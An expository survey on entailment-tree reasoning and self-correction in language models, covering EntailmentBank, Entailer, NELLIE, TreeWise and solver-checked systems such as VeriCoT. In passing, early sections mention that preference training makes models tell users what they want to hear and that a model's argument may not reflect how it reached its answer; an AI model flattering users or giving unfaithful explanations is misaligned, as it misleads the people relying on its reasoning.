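# Entailment-based reasoning chains and self-correction in language models

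## What it means to justify an answer and to correct an error

An entailment-based reasoning chain is a set of statements from which a language model's answer follows in one or more steps. Researchers build these chains to show readers what an answer is based on and to locate the mistake when the answer is false. This second use connects the chains to self-correction, in which a language model revises its own output to try to improve it. Researchers in both areas study whether a model can show that its answer follows from statements it treats as true, and whether showing this helps to find and repair its errors.

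### How a language model answers

A language model is a program that continues text. Given the words "New Orleans is in", it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. In this example from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The program adds a likely candidate to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

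Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine this computation. Developers feed the model the beginnings of passages and, after each prediction, adjust the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. A later round of training, often based on people's ratings of competing answers, makes the model more conversational and, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, better at telling users what they want to hear. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, so each new conversation starts from the same state, unaffected by earlier ones.

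This procedure does not attach reasons to an answer. A model asked for the capital of France just outputs "Paris". The best-known remedy is the chain of thought, the free-form reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022 by putting worked examples with intermediate steps into the prompt (the text that a user gives the model), and the model imitated the pattern. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to the school rule that pupils must show their working. The model's own steps become part of the text that it continues, so they can influence what it writes next.

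But a model can write down its steps without checking them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a chain of thought makes intermediate text visible but has no validator for the move from one step to the next and no mechanism for rolling back a bad one. A model can write a false step, follow it with something unrelated, and still reach the right answer. Entailment is a stricter standard for justifying an answer.

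### Entailment

A premise is a statement offered in support of another statement, called the hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if a person who accepts the premise would infer the hypothesis. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), "Two women are hugging each other" entails "Two women are showing affection". The reverse does not hold, because two women can show affection without hugging. A premise about a man running a piece of code contradicts the hypothesis that he is sleeping, while "The musicians are performing for us" leaves open whether the musicians are famous.

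Textual entailment is looser than entailment in formal logic, where premises entail a conclusion only if the conclusion is true in every case where the premises are. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces annotator instructions under which a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". Readers may also draw on common knowledge, for instance that the president of a country is one of its citizens. Ordinary English sentences can therefore serve as premises without anyone spelling out every assumption behind them.

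A chain of reasoning can seem valid and still reach a false conclusion. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), which describes a question-answering system of the same name, gives an example: seeds are often found inside fruits; a strawberry is a kind of fruit; so seeds are often found inside a strawberry. Most readers would accept this argument, but a strawberry's seeds are on the outside. The paper calls the system's chains "proofs" but concedes that they lack the guarantees of formal deduction.

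One step may need several premises together, and its conclusion may serve as a premise in another step. The steps form an entailment tree, whose leaves are the basic statements and whose root is the answer, rephrased as a declarative sentence.

### A valid step and a true conclusion

To collect examples of bad reasoning, Tafjord and colleagues had an early version of Entailer generate support for answers they knew to be wrong. One output supported the claim that a rabbit has six legs with the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs.

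The step is valid. Anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. What is wrong is the premise that animals have six legs. Validity concerns the link between premises and conclusion, and it is silent on whether the premises are true. (The Entailer paper files the rabbit under "invalid proofs", a label that there covers false premises as well as bad steps.)

A chain can also be faulty because its conclusion doesn't follow from its premises. In another of Entailer's chains, the premises are that cooking food requires heat and that fire can heat things, and the conclusion is that cooking food requires someone to build a fire. Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because other things, such as an electric hob, can supply the heat.

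A chain of reasoning can contain a false premise or an invalid step and still reach a true conclusion. For example, "A whale lives in water, because a whale is a fish and fish live in water" gets the right answer by a valid step from a false premise. A checker therefore has to examine every basic statement and, separately, every step, which marking the final answer right or wrong does not do.

### What the model holds true, and how it got there

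A model's "belief" is a working definition here, not a claim about minds. Tafjord and colleagues count X among a model's beliefs if the model answers "yes" to the question "Is X true?", and they prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because X may be false. *Are language models rational?* (2024) treats truth as the standard for a correct belief and an untrue belief as defective, which is the sense in which a belief can need repair.

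A single "yes" is weak evidence that a model believes something. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, credit a model with a belief only if it gives the answer when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive, and the answer agrees with its answers to related questions. If the answers conflict, they record no belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any one output reflects only noisily, and they object to equating one response with the belief itself. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

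These are fair objections, and the yes-or-no test is still worth using mostly because a program can easily run it on every statement in a chain. The test is weak when a model affirms two contradictory statements. Tafjord and colleagues admit that it is then unclear what the model believes, and Entailer has no way of handling such cases.

Given that definition, a chain is truthful if the model affirms every statement in it. The name is misleading, because a model that answers "yes" when asked whether animals have six legs can offer the rabbit chain and still be truthful in this sense. Other writers would call this honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable given the agent's own beliefs, and distinguishes it from the answer that matches the facts. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction between honesty and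 accuracy. A truthful chain is therefore evidence of what the model believes, and only indirectly of what is true.

A chain is faithful, in the usual sense, if it shows how the model actually reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this sense in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. Tafjord and colleagues use "faithful" in a weaker sense, to mean that the answer follows from the chain. This weaker sense doesn't rule out a model choosing its answer by a crude shortcut and then composing a flawless argument that entails the answer but had no part in producing it. Oana-Maria Camburu likewise warns, in a definition quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), that a correct argument for the answer is independent of how the model decided.

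Faithfulness needs its own tests because people can't judge it by reading the chain. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure only plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Even text written before the answer may be unfaithful. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, raises the possibility that the content of the written steps matters less than the extra computation they allow.

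### From a wrong answer to a faulty belief or step

If every leaf of an entailment tree is true and every step is valid, the answer at the root is true. So if the answer is false, at least one leaf is false or at least one step is invalid, which makes the tree useful for correcting errors. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022) make this argument in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* and use it as the basis for TeachMe, a system in which users correct the model's beliefs.

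The tree makes an error easier to find because there are fewer places to look. Entailer runs on a model with about 11 billion weights, and an error could lie anywhere among them, in a form that no one can read. The tree has only n + m candidates, all in plain English or close to it. In the rabbit example, the three candidates are the two premises and the step that joins them.

Extending the chain adds more to check and can change where the error appears. Suppose the model had in turn supported "animals have six legs" with "insects have six legs" and "insects are animals". The tree now has three leaves, all true, and two steps. The lower step is invalid because it generalizes from some animals to all of them. The same mistake looks like a false belief in the short chain and bad reasoning in the long one.

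Under the everyday definition of entailment, a wrong answer is strong evidence, but not proof, of a fault in the list, because everyday language is loose. Tafjord and colleagues found that some of Entailer's "wrong" answers came from faulty questions, for example where it was unclear whether "animal" included humans. The strawberry example also shows that acceptable premises can lead by an acceptable step to a false conclusion. This risk grows with the length of the chain. If each step holds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, five steps all hold only about 77 percent of the time.

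One larger limit of the argument is that it starts from the premise that the answer is wrong, and that premise has to come from outside the chain. In TeachMe, it comes from a teacher who asks questions whose answers the teacher already knows. Without such a teacher, a reader who had never seen a rabbit would find the chain's conclusion that rabbits have six legs well supported. Doubt can arise in other ways, most usefully when the model also labels as true a statement that conflicts with the answer.

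The argument also doesn't show which statement is wrong. In a truthful chain, the model has already affirmed every statement, so asking it the same questions again is unlikely to identify the false one. Guessing is risky because several edits would block the bad conclusion without all of them correcting the error. Removing "a rabbit is an animal" would block the conclusion that rabbits have six legs, but would still let the model conclude that horses do. Choosing the right edit requires information from outside the chain, such as a reference book or the model's own affirmation that horses are animals and have four legs.

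This argument concerns statements, so it holds whether or not the chain is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Repair does depend on faithfulness. If the model reached its answer another way, a user can correct the chain without changing the answer.

### Where a correction lands and what prompts it

The smallest kind of correction changes one answer. For example, a user adds "not all animals have six legs" to the conversation and asks again, so the model generates its new answer from text that includes the correction. If this helps, the effect usually lasts only until the conversation ends.

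A developer can make a correction last by storing it outside the model, as TeachMe does. The model's weights stay frozen. A search program retrieves stored corrections similar to a new question, and the model receives them with the question. People can read the stored corrections and delete them. A correction takes effect only if the search finds it and the model uses it. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues say the added text encourages the model to use the correction but does not force it to.

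A developer can also correct an error by changing the model's weights, through further training or a targeted edit. This removes the need to retrieve anything. But the same weights affect many other answers, so the change can make those worse. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues cite such uncontrolled side effects as a reason not to change the weights.

Where a correction is made is a separate question from what signals the need for it. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, define self-correction as the use of language models to refine responses at the time of answering, possibly with outside help. Typically, the model gives a first answer, receives feedback on it, and writes a revision. They sort the methods by the source of the feedback, and *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) sorts them in much the same way.

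In intrinsic self-correction, a model is prompted to criticise its own answer without outside feedback or new information. Researchers hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one.

Feedback can instead come from outside the model, such as from a program that runs its code, a proof assistant (software that verifies formal proofs), a search engine, or a person. In some experiments, researchers told the model whether its answer matched the official one. Kamoi and colleagues call that setting unrealistic because the official answer is not available in real use. The teacher in TeachMe does know the answer, but the feedback is meant to improve the model's answers to later questions.

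The remaining source is training on examples of mistakes and repairs, which developers can use to make a model better at spotting errors. This training stores a general reviewing skill in the model's weights, but each correction the model then makes may change only the answer it is reviewing, not the weights.

The source of the feedback determines what a successful correction shows about a model. If a model rewrites a program after a test has failed, it has shown that it can use an error message, but not that it would have noticed the bug unaided. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) makes the general point that improvement with external feedback does not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

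## Building a chain of statements that entails the answer

A model can learn to write entailment trees by imitating good examples, but no collection of multi-step examples existed before 2021. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first, EntailmentBank, which contains 1,840 grade-school science questions, each with its correct answer and a hand-built tree that leads to that answer.

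### EntailmentBank

Three trained student annotators built the trees in a drag-and-drop program. For each question, the program showed them a pool of possibly relevant science facts, and they could add their own. Every step had to be a conclusion that a person would typically draw, and a tree was supposed to include everything a young child would need to answer the question. Each tree took about 20 minutes, and the whole collection took roughly 600 paid hours.

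The steps are small. For example, one combines "when a light wave hits a reflective object, the light wave will be reflected" with "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" to give the conclusion that a mirror reflects light waves. The trees average 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half of them have only one or two steps, and the largest have 17.

Dalvi and colleagues then trained a language model with 11 billion weights to write such trees. The model received the correct answer, already rephrased as a hypothesis, and had to show how it followed. In the easiest setting, the model also received exactly the facts that the tree needed, and 35.3% of its trees matched the hand-built ones completely. When the researchers added irrelevant sentences to bring the total to 30, the figure fell to 25.6%. In the hardest setting, a search program had to find the facts in the whole collection, and only 2.9%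 of the trees matched completely. The search program found 66.1% of the necessary facts on average, so the model often lacked facts it needed to build a matching tree.

These figures understate the model's performance because the scoring rejects valid arguments with a different structure. For example, one tree may join three premises at once, while another joins two and then adds the third. When the researchers read 50 trees from the easiest setting themselves, they accepted 58%.

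They also checked 100 single steps from imperfect trees. Thirty were correct and another 13 were nearly correct. Among the steps that failed, 47% had a conclusion that did not follow from the premises, usually because the model had used a fact from its input without listing it as a premise. Another 41% repeated a premise as the conclusion. The remaining 12% were sound but irrelevant, or differed from the hand-built version.

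Even when the model started from the right facts, it could make bad inferences from them. One question was whether a person can see someone in a dark room. The model was given the correct answer, which was no, and chose the right facts as leaves. But it then combined "a person is in a dark room" with "a person is looking into the dark room" and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside.

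A model starts a new question without the answer or a list of the relevant facts. Dalvi and colleagues tested a version of their model that had to write every statement itself, including the leaves. On questions from several other fields, about 35% of the trees in a sample were valid and contained information beyond the question. They also split the trees into single steps and trained a model on those, so that a user could pick any premise and ask for the support beneath it. Entailer, released the following year, repeats such steps without a user and checks each one.

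### How Entailer builds a chain

Entailer has to both choose an answer and support it. It first turns each option of a multiple-choice question into a hypothesis, so "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow?" becomes "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". A true-or-false question gives two hypotheses. If the question has no options, another question-answering system, Macaw, supplies candidate answers.

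The model then writes premises for each hypothesis. For "A paperclip is made of metal", it might write "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". A control program has the model do this several times, with some randomness, to produce different arguments to choose from.

Next comes the check. The program queries the same model about each premise on its own and gets back a score from 0 to 1, based on the probability that the model assigns to the word "true". A separate query asks whether the hypothesis would follow if the premises were true. The program throws out any argument in which one of these scores is below 0.5. For the rest it multiplies the scores:

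proof score = (score of premise 1) × (score of premise 2) × … × (score of the step)

Entailer keeps the argument with the highest product. It then treats each premise as a new hypothesis and looks for support in the same way, down to a fixed maximum depth. A premise keeps its new support only if the proof score is higher than the model's direct confidence in the premise. Otherwise the program deletes the support and the premise becomes a leaf. If the support is kept, the premise's higher score is used to compute the scores of everything above it. Entailer then gives the answer whose hypothesis has the best-scoring proof.

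No score exceeds 1, so a proof can never score higher than its final step. If that step scores 0.90 and the model's confidence in the statement is already 0.95, the program saves work by not examining the premises further.

The same model writes and scores arguments, so its training data had to include bad arguments as well as good ones. EntailmentBank supplied 4,175 valid steps but no invalid ones, so Tafjord and colleagues had crowdworkers label 3,673 arguments for wrong answers. The workers judged whether each premise was true and, separately, whether the conclusion would follow if all the premises were true. The researchers then tested the model on new sets of questions without further training.

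### A suit of armor, with numbers

Entailer had low confidence in its answer to whether a suit of armor conducts electricity, but high confidence that a suit of armor is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. Tafjord and colleagues give this as an example of the kind of question where proofs help most. They report no scores for it, so the scores here are invented.

Suppose a model's direct belief in "a suit of armor conducts electricity" is 0.60. It scores "a suit of armor is made of metal" at 0.98, "metals conduct electricity" at 0.97, and the step from these premises to the conclusion at 0.95. The proof score is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is higher than the direct belief because both premises and the step score highly.

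This can change the answer. If the model's direct belief in a rival option were 0.65, the model would pick the rival when guessing directly. But it would pick the armor when comparing proofs, as long as the best proof for the rival scored below 0.90.

The program would now try to support the premises. Suppose it finds two statements, each scoring 0.99, that together imply that metals conduct electricity, and that the step scores 0.98. The product is about 0.96. That is lower than the 0.97 the model gave the premise directly, so the program discards the extra layer and the tree stops there. (The original hypothesis is an exception to this rule. The program always gives it at least one step of support, even if a direct guess would score higher, because otherwise some answers would come with no argument at all.)

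### Why long chains score badly

The proof score is a product of numbers below 1, so it shrinks as the tree grows. If every step has two premises, a tree with *n* steps has 2*n* + 1 scores to multiply. If every score is 0.97, the proof score is 0.91 for one step, 0.81 for three, 0.72 for five and 0.53 for ten. A tree with 17 steps, like the largest in EntailmentBank, would get 0.34 even though no single part looked doubtful.

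Whether that is too harsh depends on how the errors are related. The product is the probability that the whole argument holds only if the scores are accurate probabilities and the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one place makes a mistake in another neither more nor less likely. If the scores are accurate, the probability that both premises and the step in the armor example all hold is at least 0.90, when the possible errors never coincide (1 − 0.02 − 0.03 − 0.05), and at most 0.95, the lowest of the three scores. Independence hardly matters in that example, but it matters a great deal in the ten-step tree, where the same reasoning gives a range from 0.37 to 0.97 and the product is 0.53.

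Independence is also a doubtful assumption for Entailer, because one model writes and scores everything. A single misconception about metals could make four statements wrong, and multiplying their scores would then count the same error four times, making the product too low. But the scores themselves may be inaccurate. If the model is confidently wrong about metals, it will score all four statements highly, and the product will be far too high.

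A low proof score also does not mean the hypothesis is false, because it may be true for a reason the program never found. Entailer therefore treats a proof score of 0 as "no proof".

Later systems often score a tree by its weakest part instead. The armor proof would then get 0.95, and so would any longer tree whose worst score was 0.95. This removes the penalty for length, but it always takes the most optimistic end of the range, and a tree with 35 slightly doubtful parts is riskier than a tree with three. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) compares several methods for finding errors in artificial trees of claims. Most methods' error rates rose sharply as the trees got deeper, but much less as the trees got wider. The paper's own method, ARES, held steady on the deep trees.

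### What Entailer achieved

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that usually take more than one fact to answer, and 557 from QuaRTz, which is about relationships between quantities. They compared the answers it chose by proof with the same model's direct answers, which it chose by scoring each option as true or false. On OpenBookQA, both methods got 75.2% right. On QuaRTz, the proofs got 75.4% and the direct answers 74.1%, which is not a significant difference.

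So the chains did not make the model better at answering questions. The researchers claim only that the model could give an argument for each answer without losing accuracy, and the figures support this. Allowing chains of up to three levels instead of one made no significant difference either, although about two thirds of the OBQA proofs used more than one level. Choosing the direct or the proof-based answer, whichever had the higher confidence score, did not help either, and it meant that for 16.8% of the OBQA questions the answer might not be the one with the best proof.

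Direct answers and proofs scored the same overall on OBQA, but they often disagreed. In 51 of the 500 cases, the direct answer was right and the proof led to a wrong one. If those cases come from the same setting as the 75.2%, there must be another 51 in which the proof led to the right answer and the direct answer was wrong. The two methods would then have disagreed on at least a fifth of the questions, yet combining them by confidence achieved little of the possible gain in accuracy.

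The accuracy was respectable by the standards of 2022 for a model of this size with no training on the test sets, but it was far below the best. Tafjord and colleagues cite 91.0% on OBQA for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, which had worked examples in its prompt.

### Did people find the chains convincing?

Six people at the researchers' institute compared Entailer's arguments with Macaw's explanations for the same 100 questions, without knowing that two systems had produced them. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's arguments and 34% of Macaw's. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%. They judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct and were unsure about nearly all the others.

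To explain why a penny can conduct electricity, Macaw generated only the fact that metal is a conductor. Entailer generated the statements that a penny is made of copper and that copper is a conductor, which connect the penny to a conducting material.

But the answers to all 100 questions were correct, and all of Entailer's arguments had just one step. The ratings therefore don't measure how people would judge longer chains, or how convincing the chains are when the answer is wrong. Users most need to know the second, because a clear argument for a false conclusion would be worse than no argument.

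### Where the chains went wrong

Tafjord and colleagues examined the 51 OBQA questions on which the proof had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They attributed 33% of these errors to false beliefs, 47% to bad reasoning and 20% to faults in the questions.

One of the false beliefs was that as water decreases, "plants are forced to grow closer together to conserve water". From this the model validly concluded that plants in a desert grow closer together. The check could not catch this error because the same model had generated the premise and scored it.

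The most common reasoning error, in 20% of the 51 cases, was near-repetition, where the model supported a statement with another version of the same statement plus some harmless extra fact. The step scores highly because a statement follows from itself, so the overall score is little more than the model's original guess. EntailmentBank's model made the same error. In another 10%, the reasoning was plainly invalid. In 9%, the model reasoned backwards, as in the example about cooking and building a fire. The last 8% involved exceptions to a general rule, as with the seeds inside the strawberry.

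The sample includes only questions that the model could answer directly, so it shows how proofs do harm, but not what causes all of Entailer's errors. On the assumption made above, both methods failed on about 70 other questions of the 500, and false beliefs may well account for a larger share of these errors.

On one graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, a four-option question took about 80 seconds with one-step proofs and about 360 seconds with proofs of up to three levels. The deeper proofs did not significantly improve accuracy, although a user might still want the longer explanation.

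### Ending the chain in a text

Entailer stops when the model is confident in a statement, even if the statement is false. *NELLIE* (Weir, Clark and Van Durme, 2022) changes this stopping rule. It accepts a leaf only if a sentence in a trusted collection entails it or if it is given in the question. For science questions, the collection was WorldTree, which contains about 9,000 facts written for school science and is the main source of the facts in EntailmentBank.

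NELLIE works backwards from the hypothesis, as Entailer does. It first searches the collection for a fact that entails the hypothesis. If it finds none, a language model proposes pairs of premises, other models filter out the pairs that do not entail the hypothesis, and NELLIE repeats the process for each remaining premise. A proof's score is the lowest score among its parts.

This search is much harder because, although there are many good arguments for a true statement, few end in sentences from one particular collection. Entailer considers a couple of dozen possible steps at most, while NELLIE must go through hundreds or thousands. The researchers guided the search in two ways. One is to retrieve a fact from the collection, fix it as the first premise, and have the model write only the second premise. The other is to have the model fill in a sentence pattern that is common in the collection,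 such as "… is a kind of …". Even so, they allowed the search up to 180 seconds for each answer option.

NELLIE answered 71.4% of the EntailmentBank test questions correctly, against 73.2% for Entailer, which Weir and colleagues had rebuilt for the comparison. NELLIE's premise writer had 3 billion weights to Entailer's 11 billion. With a model of the smaller size, Entailer scored 64.9% with one-step proofs and 48.7% with proofs of up to three levels. For a weak model, then, deeper reasoning from unchecked statements it generated was much less accurate than shallow reasoning, and tying the leaves of the proof to a text raised accuracy by more than the extra depth had lowered it.

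A user can also improve NELLIE by adding to the collection. On OBQA, which depends on everyday facts that WorldTree lacks, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 percentage points when the researchers added a set of common-knowledge statements. (TeachMe does something similar for Entailer with users' corrections.)

A proof tree with true leaves can still have a false conclusion. NELLIE proved that planting a tree will have a negative effect on an ecosystem because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem, and its filters did not reject the proof. Among 136 wrong answers, the most common cause was that NELLIE found no proof of the right answer. The researchers also read 50 trees for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the other 11 left something out at one step.

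### Better judges of a step

If the leaves can be looked up, the quality of a tree depends on whether the system can tell valid steps from invalid ones. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* that earlier systems learned to do this from poor examples. The crowdworkers who labelled Entailer's training steps had very general instructions and often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

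The 2024 team wrote a stricter rubric, with scores from 1 to 5 for whether each premise is relevant, is true, and adds anything to the others, and for whether the premises together are enough. One failed argument was for the claim that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises were that the canyon's landscape has changed by becoming wider, that erosion is one of the processes that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but none rules out other processes. Agreement under the rubric rose to 0.53. Some of that gain may be due to the annotators, who were four of the paper's own authors.

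They applied the rubric to about 1,000 steps that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had proposed, and only 27% passed. Almost half had at least one irrelevant premise. The filter therefore has to reject most proposed steps. The 27% is not the share of good steps in a finished tree, because these were raw proposals, some of them for wrong answers.

GPT-4 could apply the rubric moderately well, but it was too slow and expensive for a search that needs hundreds of judgements per question. Weir and colleagues had it label 24,000 steps in each of two subject areas and trained smaller models on the labels. They used these models as filters in TreeWise, a new tree-building system whose chains can end in Wikipedia passages as well as in a curated list of facts. On the EntailmentBank questions, with WorldTree as the source, TreeWise got 79.2% right with the new filters and 72.8% with ordinary ones. ChatGPT got 68.7%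 by writing whole trees in one go, with several attempts to choose from.

This is some of the better evidence that checking steps carefully leads to more correct answers, because only the filters changed between the 72.8% and 79.2% results. The researchers also report better trees, but GPT-4 graded them with the same rubric it had used to label the training data. A filter that had learned to match GPT-4's judgments would do well on that test even if those judgments were poor. TreeWise scored only 51.3% on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts scattered across Wikipedia.

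A search can also fail because nobody has written down the obvious fact it needs. Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Microtheories*, filled such gaps with facts that GPT-4 wrote while explaining the answers to training questions. TreeWise could trace 84% of the correct answers to a set of science test questions back to Wikipedia alone, and 92% when it also had GPT-4's roughly 20,000 facts. Its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 78%. But three quarters of the supporting facts now came from GPT-4, so the chains rested mostly on a model's beliefs, as Entailer's had, and were not grounded in the sense that NELLIE's were. Unlike Entailer's, these beliefs were in a fixed list that a person could inspect before anyone asked a question.

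### Trees from current models

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 prompt a general-purpose model for a tree instead of using a specially trained one. *ARCHE* (2025) has models lay out the reasoning in the introductions of scientific papers as trees, with every source sentence labelled so that a reader can trace each premise. A program then checks the form and logic of each tree, and the model has to revise any tree with errors. Some models have to revise more often than others, which gives a rough measure of how well each one builds a tree at the first attempt.

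Another approach is to let the model reason freely and find the structure afterwards. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to identify, for each step in a finished chain of thought, the earlier steps it directly relies on. A reader who doubts a step can see from the resulting tree of premises which earlier steps to check. But because GPT-5 is reconstructing the links, it may supply a sensible connection that was not part of the original reasoning.

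Ordinary arguments leave premises out, and *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) uses a language model to supply them. Given a premise and a claim, the model writes one to three short statements that lead from the first to the second. It also writes a rival chain that leads to a different conclusion. Other programs then translate the sentences into formal logic. The model's task is easier than Entailer's, in which the model isn't told which claim the premises should reach.

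Producing a fully correct tree is still hard for small models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trains models of 2 to 4 billion weights to write their reasoning as a graph that a program can run. It uses EntailmentBank's strict measure, which counts a tree as wrong if it contains any error. When the same models were trained on ordinary chains of thought and answers instead, only about 4% of their proofs on the entailment questions were entirely correct, and the best model reached 10%.

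*Prove What You Can* (2026) requires less in the tree itself. The model writes a compact proof in plain English and predicts whether the premises entail the conclusion, its negation, or neither. The prompt defines what counts as a proof in each case. For example, to show that "A or B" is false, the model must establish both "not A" and "not B". Software then translates each step into formal logic and checks it.

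## Checking each step with a logic solver

Entailer, NELLIE and TreeWise all rely on language models to judge whether a step is valid, and a language model can accept a bad step because it sounds right. A logic solver is an ordinary program that checks validity by calculation. But it works only on formulas, so the premises and conclusion first have to be translated from English, usually by a language model, and some risk of accepting a bad step remains.

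### How well a model checks its own steps

A language model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ChatGPT. The question was how much more likely a person is to roll a number above 3 with a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct calculation is 50% − 25% = 25%. ChatGPT counted two numbers above 3 instead of three, and three ways of rolling two even numbers instead of nine. This gave it probabilities of 1/3 and 1/12, which are both wrong but also differ by 25%.

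The researchers collected 50 sound and 50 faulty chains from each of six problem sets, mostly arithmetic, and had ChatGPT classify them. When given a whole chain at once, it accepted 97% of the sound chains but rejected only 7% of the faulty ones. Its overall accuracy was 52%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Ling and colleagues suspected that irrelevant material was distracting the model, so they had it number every premise and cite the ones it used in each step. A program could then show the model one step at a time with only the cited premises. ChatGPT now caught 54% of the faulty chains and accepted 85% of the sound ones, for an overall accuracy of 69%. Accuracy fell to 57% when the model saw all the premises, and to 53% when the worked example was removed from the prompt.

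Nearly half of the faulty chains still passed the check. Results hardly improved on one set of problems, in which the model had to join the last letters of several words. Each step in these problems depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to leave out.

The researchers also used the check as a filter. The model wrote ten chains for each problem, a program discarded every chain with a rejected step, and the remaining chains voted on the answer. This was slightly less accurate than letting all ten chains vote, partly because the filter removed chains with a right answer but a flawed argument. In one such chain, the model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only one of the two premises it had used. Rejecting that chain makes sense only if sound arguments matter as well as right answers.

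### From sentences to formulas

To test a step, a solver takes the premises and the negation of the conclusion, and searches for a situation in which they are all true. If no such counterexample exists, the conclusion follows from the premises. A solver would therefore reject Entailer's argument about cooking and building a fire, and accept the one about the six-legged rabbit, whose only fault is a false premise.

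A solver also has no common knowledge. Anyone who reads that a woman is playing the violin will agree that she is playing an instrument, but the solver can't reach that conclusion unless the premises include "every violin is an instrument". Everyday arguments leave out many such statements, and all of them have to be added to the premises.

The violin example comes from Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*. Their system, Explanation-Refiner, starts from an answer and a short explanation written by a person. A language model translates both into formal logic, a task called autoformalization, and drafts a proof. The proof assistant Isabelle then checks it. If a step fails, the model receives the failed step and the error message, rewrites the explanation and tries again, up to ten times.

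With GPT-4, the share of explanations that passed rose from 36% to 84% for descriptions of everyday scenes, where each explanation is a single sentence. It rose from 12% to 55% for science questions with two supporting facts, and from 2% to 37% for questions from WorldTree, which can need up to 16 facts.

Many explanations failed at first because the model's formulas contained syntax errors and Isabelle could not process them, so the low starting figures don't mean that people had written bad explanations. Translation also explains much of the difference between models. Llama 2, a much weaker model, got 7% of the everyday explanations to pass when it wrote its own formulas and 65% when GPT-4 wrote them.

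The system cannot catch a wrong answer, because it starts with the correct one and edits the explanation until the answer follows. This could easily produce false or empty explanations, so the researchers had people read the results. The readers found few false statements; about one in 55 of GPT-4's explanations for the two-fact questions contained one. A typical error was the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is not true of snakes. Some of the WorldTree explanations merely reworded the premise and the conclusion.

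### How VeriCoT works

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply a solver to the chain of thought that a model writes before giving an answer, which may be wrong. Their system, VeriCoT, goes through the chain from the beginning and keeps a growing list of established statements in first-order logic, a formal language that can express properties, relations, and claims about "every" or "some" thing.

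Feng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a question about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under the rules in a document, benefits go to children younger than 21 who share a home with a parent. The model is asked whether Charlie qualifies in 2023 and answers yes, in four steps.

The first step repeats the facts about Charlie, and a language model translates it into formulas such as birthYear(charlie) = 2005. VeriCoT then runs the solver to check whether the new statement contradicts the established ones and, if it doesn't, runs it again to check whether the statement follows from them. Nothing has been established yet, so the statement does neither. The language model therefore has to find premises that support the step, which it does in the question, and VeriCoT adds both the premises and the step to the established statements.

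Next comes the claim that Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023, or age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. The list has his year of birth but no statement about how ages work, so the claim doesn't follow yet. This time the language model supplies a premise from common sense, that a person's age in any year is at most that year minus their year of birth:

age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the solver can now derive the claim.

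The third step is that a child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. The document contains a stronger rule, which covers everyone under 21, so VeriCoT adds that rule and the step follows. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows from the list without any new premise.

A chain passes only if every step follows. VeriCoT gives a failed step one of three labels. A step is "untranslatable" if the language model can't express it in the available logic after several attempts, a "contradiction" if it conflicts with the established statements, and "ungrounded" if no acceptable premises make it follow.

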